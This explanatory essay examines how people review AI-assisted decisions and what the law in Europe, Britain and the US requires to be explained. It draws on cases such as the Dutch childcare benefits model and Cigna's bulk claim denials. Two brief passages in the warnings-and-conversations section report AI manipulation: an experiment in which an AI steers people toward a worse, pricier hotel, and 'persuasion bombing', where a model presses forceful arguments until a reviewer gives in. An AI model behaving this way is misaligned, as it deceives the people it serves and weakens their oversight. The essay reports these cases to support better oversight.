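Better AI can also weaken reviewers' motivation to check its work. A careful reviewer will regularly find errors if a model is wrong about one file in five, but may check files for days and find none if it is wrong about one in 200. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

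In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with help from an AI. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. A good explanation could make this problem worse, since it gives reviewers another reason to think the AI has already done the work.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

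One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately got a suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which could make those designs hard to introduce at work.

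Deciding first has another drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it, so deciding first can replace some overreliance on the AI with underreliance.

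*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes software that builds this approach into document review. Reviewers complete their own assessment before they can see the AI's. The software then shows the two side by side, marks the differences and links each of the AI's verdicts to passages in the document and to the relevant policy. These links could make disagreements much easier to settle. But reviewers still do the whole assessment themselves, so an organisation that bought the AI to save time would save little.

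Making people do part of the work may be a compromise, but results so far are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. These reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but less than full explanations did. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most, so the reviewers who most need help may not benefit even when the average improves.

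### Warnings and conversations

Software can also warn people when an AI may be misleading them. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI steered people towards a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people who got no warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who got a warning during the conversation.

Adding cognitive forcing to the warning didn't make it more effective. People who received both didn't differ significantly from those who received no warning or only the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the extra step weakened the warning. The warning was also about manipulation by the AI, and a bank would find it harder to build software that detects when a loan model has made an ordinary mistake.

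A more popular idea is to let reviewers ask the software follow-up questions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, using a readable model that predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They trained it on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Forty-two people studied charts of the model's behaviour, with help from either a chatbot or a fixed list of questions and answers, and then made their own predictions.

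The participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They also identified where the model went wrong in about 33% of questions, twice the rate expected from guessing. This is encouraging, because people know enough about cycling to recognise an implausible rule. But everyone had charts and had practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, so the experiment can't show how much the charts contributed.

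The study also found no difference between the chatbot and the fixed list, although a group of 42 is too small to rule out a modest difference. Participants didn't use either kind of help much, and they spent 74 minutes on the study, far longer than most reviewers could spend learning about a model.

A conversation can also go wrong if the AI defends its answer. Randazzo, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, describes "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to a person's checks with increasingly forceful arguments for its answer until the person gives in. Suggested precautions include checking facts outside the chat and having a second AI criticise the first one's output. A model may also abandon a correct answer when challenged, so the reviewer can't treat its reply as an independent check.

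Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think it is more promising to change which cases people review. A second model estimates which cases the first can handle and refers only the rest to a reviewer. This addresses the problem of motivation, because reviewers who know that the AI has probably made a mistake have good reason to look for it, and an explanation could help them find it. But the second model will sometimes wrongly estimate that the first can handle a case, and nobody will review that case before the bank acts on it.

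## What reviewers see and write down at work

Participants in the experiments had a case to examine and usually had time to think about it. Some organisations have given their reviewers much less information and time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, and its developers built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

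The official checked the application by hand and could label it fraudulent, but had no information about why its score was high. Spending more time on the file would not have revealed that citizenship had affected the score.

The official could still find something wrong. Amnesty International reports that families faced severe consequences for missing a signature on a childcare contract or paying their own contribution late. An official who wrote "signature missing" would have recorded a true reason, but not why they were examining this family instead of another with the same signature missing.

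A record can also mislead when every entry in it is correct. Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 non-citizens apply, and 10% of each group forget a signature. The model sends officials 100 of the citizens' files and 400 of the non-citizens', chosen without regard to signatures. Careful officials will find about 10 missing signatures in the first group and 40 in the second, so non-citizens will seem to make four times as many mistakes. The Dutch model could also learn from experience, and a model that learned from these 50 entries might send officials even more non-citizens' files.

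Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. In July 2020, after the model had been running for about seven years, the Dutch Data Protection Authority established that nationality played a part in it. The government argued that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen doesn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty International rejects that argument. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause of the scandal. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection, and their harsh repayment rules would probably have ruined some families even if officials had known the reason for every score.

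### Cigna's bulk denials

At the US health insurer Cigna, any doctor could understand why the software flagged a claim for denial. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), lists tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one necessary. It flags a claim if the diagnosis code isn't listed for that test or treatment. It matches codes by a fixed rule and uses no machine learning.

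In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said that the doctors didn't see patients' records and signed the denials in batches, and one former doctor described clicking through 50 in 10 seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

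Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received a letter from Cigna denying coverage for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director had signed the letter. The test had confirmed that van Terheyden had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

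If ProPublica's account is right, the letter presented a mismatch between two codes as a doctor's judgement about a patient. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that patients may assume a doctor can explain an AI's diagnosis just because the doctor approved it, even if the doctor can't explain it either. A signature on a denial letter could have a similar effect. Here, though, the doctor could have looked up the rule and explained the denial in one sentence.

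Cigna disputes this account, saying that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Because the check happens after treatment, it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. Doctors can also resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code, which Cigna mentions in its letters to them. These figures don't contradict ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software would have checked about 5 million claims in those two months.

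Cigna also replied that PxDx uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and in a court filing Cigna (2025) again denied that it is an "algorithm". Most programmers would call PxDx an algorithm because it is a step-by-step procedure. But Cigna is right that matching codes isn't AI as people now use the term, so the case shows that a reviewer may do little even when the software is easy to understand.

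Patients sued Cigna in 2023. On 31 March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some of their legal claims (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Three plaintiffs lost the right to sue over PxDx because, according to Cigna, the software had never processed their insurance claims. The judge let other parts of the case continue. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software. The judge rejected a reading that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, 2025, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*).

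That ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of a wider group. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Reviewing AI-written code

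Programmers who review AI-written code can see everything the AI produced, but there may be too much to read. A proposed change to a program, called a pull request, arrives with a description. The reviewer reads the altered lines, comments on them, and can edit the change, send it back, reject it or approve it.

AI agents now write many of these changes. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year and lines of code per change rose 106%, which implies roughly three times as much code per developer. Reviewers are completing a smaller share of reviews within 24 hours, and some large groups have thousands of reviews waiting.

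Public code projects offer a more detailed view, because anyone can read their reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. Its counts imply the following:

| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12% |
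| People only | 1,316 | 4% |

People recorded a review on only about 16% of the changes. They may have read others without commenting, so the share they read is probably higher. But if a maintainer approves a change without commenting, nobody can later tell what they checked.

Other evidence is less worrying. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people accept agents' changes faster than human-written ones, but that the share of agents' changes without a review has been falling. Projects that skip some reviews seem to take the risk into account, since they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. People may also work harder when they review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written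 code.

The agent often also writes the description that a reviewer reads first. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster when these descriptions were better structured, although the structure may not have been the cause. A clear description could speed up a review by making the code easier to check or by making checking seem less necessary.

Many reviewers doubt how well they understand what they approve. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if human reviewers appear to be struggling.

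Still, code is much easier to explain than a loan score. A reviewer with enough time can work out what each line does and run the program to check. The pull request records the changed lines, the comments and the name of whoever approved the change. It usually doesn't record the instructions the agent received or the approaches it tried and abandoned, so a programmer who reads the code a year later may understand how it works but not why the agent wrote it that way.

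### Decisions that pass through several companies

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, which Piernot wrote with Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions. Different companies often control different parts of the chain, so an organisation with a legal duty to explain its decisions about people may lack the evidence to do so.

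Suppose the bank in the loan example rents its lending software from a vendor. The vendor sends each application, instructions and some passages from the bank's lending policy to a language model that a third company runs. The vendor then converts the model's answer into a score. The bank's log contains only the application and the result, "refuse".

The applicant complains seven months later, so the bank resubmits her file, and this time the software approves it. The model company may have updated its model, the vendor may have rewritten the instructions or retrieved different passages, or the bank may have changed its own cutoff. It's also possible that nothing changed, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Piernot notes that companies often record what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings,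 thresholds or later processing. Without those records, the bank can't tell which explanation is right, and the employee who confirmed the refusal never saw that information.

To reconstruct the decision, someone would need a record of:

- the exact input to the model, including its instructions and any documents the software retrieved,
- the model's version and settings,
- the raw output, and every step that turned it into a score or recommendation,
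- the cutoff and policy in force that day,
- the explanation on the reviewer's screen, and the method that produced it,
- which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long,
- what the reviewer decided and changed, and whether they had seen the AI's answer first, and
- the reviewer's reasons, with separate fields for the evidence about the applicant, the bank's policy and anything the reviewer believes about the model.

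The separate fields would prevent confusion over an entry such as "Refused: debt high relative to income", which could describe the payslips, the policy or the model.

Some information concerns the whole system and needs to be recorded only once. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US government agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo would also require new legal procedures when an update to a system effectively changes the rule the agency applies.

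A complete record stores a lot of personal data, and suppliers may not want to share their prompts. It also shows only what happened, so finding out why the model refused the applicant would still take experiments, such as rerunning her file with a different postcode. Those experiments need the old model as well as a record of its version number, and a bank that rents a model can't be sure the old one will stay available unless its contract guarantees it.

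### Whether people know their own reasons

Software can automatically log everything on that list except the reviewer's reasons, which depend on what the reviewer believes about their own decision.

People can be sincerely wrong about why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, no shopper mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, almost all the shoppers said no.

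In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The researchers had chosen some pairs to prompt a particular answer, such as "ocean–moon" for the detergent Tide. On average, these pairs doubled the chance of the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

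Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, without observing what did. When people who hadn't taken part heard about some of the experiments, they guessed the same causes that participants reported. On this theory, people's explanations will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. A reviewer who refuses a loan to someone with enormous debts, and gives the debts as the reason, is probably giving the real reason.

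In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Newell and Shanks point out a weakness in the stockings experiment. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have affected their choices only through the order of inspection, and their denials that it mattered would have been less mistaken than they look.

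Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, because they knew what each person had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they handed the person the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. On three of the 15 trials, they used sleight of hand to give the person the other photograph instead.

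People noticed the swap immediately in 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and in at most 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. When the researchers compared these explanations with ones for real choices, they found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. The researchers call this effect "choice blindness".

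The effect isn't limited to trivial choices, although a loan officer with payslips has firmer grounds for a decision than someone quickly picking a face they like. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed some of the moral statements that people had just rated on a questionnaire, and many then argued for the opposite of their original position.

For someone reviewing AI outputs, the most likely hidden influence is the AI's answer. In Lane and colleagues' MIT Solve experiment, when GPT-4 rejected submissions on a matter of judgement, its recommendation alone changed about 20 in every 100 screening decisions. A screener could explain any of these decisions by pointing to a weakness in the submission. The weakness might be real, and the screener might sincerely believe it was the reason for the decision. The same could be true of the bank employee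 who sees "14%", reads the payslips and writes "debt high relative to income".

### Whether people are easier to inspect than models

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that if people can't reliably report what caused their own decisions, it may seem unfair to expect more from a machine. People ask judges for their reasons, not for a description of their brain activity, and the paper argues that they should ask AI systems for the same kind of reasons. By this standard, an AI system has to give a good justification but not a causal explanation, since nobody demands one from a loan officer.

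This is right about many ordinary decisions, but people sometimes want to know what caused another person's decision. If a bank suspects that a loan officer turns applicants away because of their ethnicity, it won't be satisfied by a respectable reason in every file. It will compare how the officer treated similar applicants from different groups. Applying the same standard to a model would mean accepting justifications in most cases and looking for causes when there is reason to suspect a hidden one, as there was with the Dutch benefits model.

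Caputo goes further and suggests that models may one day be easier to inspect than officials. Governments rely on experts whose work outsiders struggle to follow. One US agency took three years, handled 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble to change a single number, its limit on fine-particle pollution. Courts usually can't judge the science in such a decision, so they check whether the agency followed the right procedure and gave reasons. Caputo thinks current AI could help courts search a record like this and question its assumptions. Later advances in reading and supervising models might allow checks on a decision's substance that are "impossible with human administrators". Caputo calls this last possibility speculative and doesn't base the proposed dossier on it.

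Part of the argument already holds, because a model is a much better subject than a person for finding out whether a particular input affected a particular decision. A bank can give a model the same file a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and the earlier copies won't affect the later results. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers because they couldn't erase one shopper's memory, move the stockings and repeat the test.

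One reply is that being able to inspect a model in principle doesn't help an organisation that has no access to it. Even developers can explain only part of what their models do, and a bank or benefits office that rents a model usually can't see inside it at all. If the supplier has replaced the version that made the decision, the office can't rerun the case either, though it can still find the official involved and ask about the decision.

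People also answer for their decisions in a way that models don't because, as Barez and colleagues point out, others can cross-examine them. An official's answer may not reveal what caused the decision, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson give. But it commits the official to a position that others can test against the next case, and an employer can discipline an official who is careless or dishonest. Caputo accepts that outsiders need to know who is responsible for an action and why it was taken, and a chain of suppliers makes that harder.

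Scale could also justify a stricter standard for models, because a flawed model can affect everyone who applies for a loan, not just the applicants assigned to one prejudiced loan officer. But a bank that finds the flaw can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of 200 employees.

The comparison also treats a person and a model as alternatives, although an organisation with human review uses both. The reviewer's account in the file may be mistaken, and a model the reviewer couldn't inspect may have partly shaped the decision. The bank could measure the model's influence by hiding the score from its employees on a random sample of files and comparing how often they refuse applicants with and without it. This would show how many refusals the score causes across the department, but not whether it caused this applicant's refusal.

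## What the law requires to be explained

An applicant may have a legal right to know what caused her refusal. How much she can find out depends on where she lives and, in some places, on how much of the decision a person made. Legislators rarely separate the three questions people can mean by "why", so a lender may owe a causal explanation under one law and little more than its rationale under another.

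### A €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and told her that her credit standing was insufficient. CK, who had a good credit score, complained to the data protection authority. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by giving her neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor a sufficient explanation of why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to tell her.

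The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This is a duty to give a causal explanation. In the loan example, even if the woman's payslips supported the reason "debt high relative to income", giving that reason wouldn't meet the duty if her score actually depended on how long she had lived at her address.

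Dun & Bradstreet couldn't meet the duty just by handing over its algorithm, because the CJEU didn't consider that a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Neither a loan applicant nor a bank employee could interpret a file of parameters. The judges suggested that a company could instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank might write, "If you had lived at your address for longer, your score would have been 7%." The judges said this could be appropriate but didn't require it, and a company that follows the suggestion still has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to give.

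Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### When a person is involved

CK's right comes from GDPR rules on decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. So a bank whose employees genuinely decide each case may owe applicants less explanation of its model than a bank that lets the software decide.

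The CJEU has made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. SCHUFA produced only the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. But *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a note on the case, explains that the bank relied heavily on the score and almost always refused the loan when it was too low. The judges therefore treated the calculation of the score as a decision in its own right, which made SCHUFA responsible for explaining it. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, one reason was that the lender probably wouldn't know the logic behind the score, so nobody could explain it if SCHUFA didn't have to.

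The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment (2023) quotes a GDPR recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law but isn't binding by itself. The recital lists the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view, to challenge the decision and "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Human intervention and explanation are separate safeguards in the recital, so providing one doesn't necessarily provide the other.

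The scope of the SCHUFA ruling is disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority thinks it can apply to AI-based decisions more generally, while IAPP expects uncertainty about cases in which the score is only one of several factors. In the loan example, the bank uses its own employee and software. The woman has a good argument that the software made the decision if the employee confirms nearly every provisional refusal, but a much weaker one if the employee often overturns them. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but the law firm White & Case's summer 2026 briefing, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes them as still under negotiation.

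### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act apply even if a person makes the final decision. Article 14 is meant to help the reviewer. It requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that reviewers can understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly and override them. Suppliers must also enable reviewers to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a machine.

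"Correctly interpret" is a modest standard. An employee can interpret a score of 14% by knowing that it is an estimated chance of default and that the estimate is less reliable for self-employed people, without knowing why the model gave this applicant that score. The article mentions interpretation tools, so a supplier might add a SHAP chart. But the article doesn't require anyone to test whether employees understand the chart. In the experiments, people often read such charts correctly but drew conclusions that the charts didn't support.

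Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision, such as an applicant, ask the organisation that made it to explain what part a high-risk AI system played and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. The right applies when the organisation based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

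The bank might answer the woman: "Our software estimated a 14% chance of default. We provisionally refuse anyone above 10%. An employee checked your documents, found that your repayments take up a large part of your salary, and confirmed the refusal." This describes the software's role and gives the bank's reasons, but it doesn't say which inputs produced the 14%. A court could decide that the main elements of a decision include the main causes of a score that nearly settled it. The wording of Article 86 doesn't clearly require this, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant who wants the causes may do better under the GDPR.

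Article 86 also applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, which would cover a model like the Dutch childcare one. An AI system that helps a doctor make a diagnosis is usually high-risk because it is part of a medical device, which comes under a different annex, so the patient can't use Article 86 to ask for an explanation of its output.

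Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act have different start dates. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act containing Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A summary on Mondaq lists credit assessment among the uses affected by the delay. Article 86 is in a later chapter that the amendment didn't postpone, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that this date is unchanged.

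The Article 86 right to an explanation may not be usable yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that the annex already names credit scoring and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too, but did not.

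### Rules for lenders

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, if a lender's assessment of an applicant involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. The intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing, a chance for the applicant to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

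Because the directive uses the word "involves", a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the result. The directive also comes closer than the other rules to the idea that human review makes AI explainable, since it treats the explanation as part of the human intervention. But an employee can't explain the logic of the processing from payslips. The bank has to give the employee information about that logic first, or the applicant will hear the employee's own reasons presented as the model's.

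In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the restrictions on automated decisions with new ones, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions using software alone, though tighter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. But they have to tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations have to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations that define meaningful involvement more precisely.

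A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds would have trouble passing any serious version of this test. But the test measures a person's part in the decision, not their understanding of the model, so an employee who spends half an hour on a loan file might easily pass without knowing anything about why the model scored the applicant as it did. The woman would then lose the safeguards that come with automated decisions, even though the score may have changed the employee's mind. British courts can take account of the CK judgment but don't have to follow it.

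Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. These requirements apply even when the lender uses a model that is too complicated to explain.

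The official commentary on Regulation B requires a causal explanation. If a lender refuses someone because of a score, the reasons it gives must be factors that the scoring system actually used. It can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If the woman's score depended mainly on her time at her address, an American lender would have to tell her so, and couldn't cite her debts instead because they sound more sensible. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a notice can list "length of residence" without stating that the residence was too short.

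The commentary also accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. Suppose the woman gets 20 points for debt and 15 for time at address. People who barely passed average 30 and 20, so she falls 10 points short on debt and 5 on address. All applicants average 32 and 30, so she falls 12 points short on debt and 15 on address. Switching methods changes the main reason from debt to address, although the woman and the model stay the same.

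| Rule | Who explains to whom | Kind of "why" | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as read in the CK case | Company that made the automated decision, to the person affected | Causal explanation | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Supplier, through the system's design, to the reviewer | Whatever the reviewer needs to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system, to the person affected | Decision rationale and the AI's role | 2 August 2026, though possibly not usable yet |
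| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender, to the applicant | Causal explanation and decision rationale | 20 November 2026 |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Organisation that made the decision, to the person affected | Information about the decision, of no specified kind | February 2026 |
| US Regulation B | Lender, to the applicant | Causal explanation, limited to the main factors | Already applies |

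None of these rules requires a lender to show that a refusal was correct. An applicant who thinks it was wrong usually has to ask for a review or contest it, and supporters of a right to explanation often argue that explanations help people do this.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

Contesting a decision requires different information from getting a better one next time. An applicant who is told that a £45,000 income would have secured the loan can look for a better-paid job, but that assumes the refusal was right. To contest it, she needs evidence that it was wrong.

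Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations provide very little evidence of this kind. Suppose LIME shows that, for applicants like her, asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That seems absurd, but if she used it to argue that the model is faulty, she would show at most that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models make such errors, and this model's estimate for her could still be accurate.

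Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If the model would have approved someone almost identical to her, one of the two decisions may be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. The difference might also be justified. A lender can reasonably refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old with the same finances, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, one of which is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 65 refuse the woman while 35 approve her. Either 35 or 65 of the models are wrong, depending on whether she should be refused or approved, so a model chosen at random has at least a 35% chance of getting her case wrong. A decision is "wrong" here if it differs from the one the bank's cutoff would give for her true chance of default,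 given the facts in her file.

This figure is useful, but it describes the choice of a model and not the woman's finances, so it doesn't mean she has a 35% chance of deserving the loan. The models could also agree and still be wrong. If all 100 learned from records that treated people from her district unfairly, they might all refuse her, and the calculation would give a minimum error of zero.

Incorrect data is stronger evidence. If a clerk left a digit off the woman's salary, she can show the bank her payslip, and the bank can rerun the model with the correct figure. If the model then approves her, the bank can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data held about them and to have limited "what-if" access, so they can try different inputs and see the results.

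The applicant could also offer facts that the model didn't use, such as a letter from her employer promising a permanent job. Similarly, a student accused of using AI to cheat might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less. A real bank can't simply put a letter into its model, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the letter changes her chance of repaying. Human review has a clear advantage here because an employee can weigh evidence that the model can't take as input.

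Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to this evidence. The right to express a point of view could include submitting new facts, and the right to an explanation could include letting people test how different data would change the result. The CK judgment gives this reading some support, since the judges suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. But telling someone about one alternative is much less than letting them choose which alternatives to test. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training many models and answering applicants' queries would cost money and might expose company secrets.

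### Asking the model more than once

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they set a lower standard. They ask whether the information shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn the decision. An explanation can easily justify a review without justifying a reversal.

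Huang and Grote's best example is discrimination. If an applicant learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", that sentence alone may be enough grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside such ethical objections and focus on whether a decision is accurate, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

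Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected candidate that one more internship would have secured an interview, even if being white would have secured one too. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing true explanations that suit the decision-maker. Checking one protected characteristic at a time isn't enough, because a model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, even if changing race or sex alone would have made no difference. Three characteristics give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

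A counterfactual is also an inefficient way to find a mistake in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows hers is already lower, she will spot the error. She won't spot it if the bank tells her that a larger deposit would have helped. It would be simpler to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct.

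Even with the right counterfactual, a person may need expert knowledge to challenge a prediction. In another of their examples, a hospital model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't fit him. He can make that argument only if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are connected.

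Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. The number of tests would have to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The woman who was refused a loan might use one test to correct her salary and another to change her postcode. A case worker who had seen other refusals from her district would know the postcode was worth testing.

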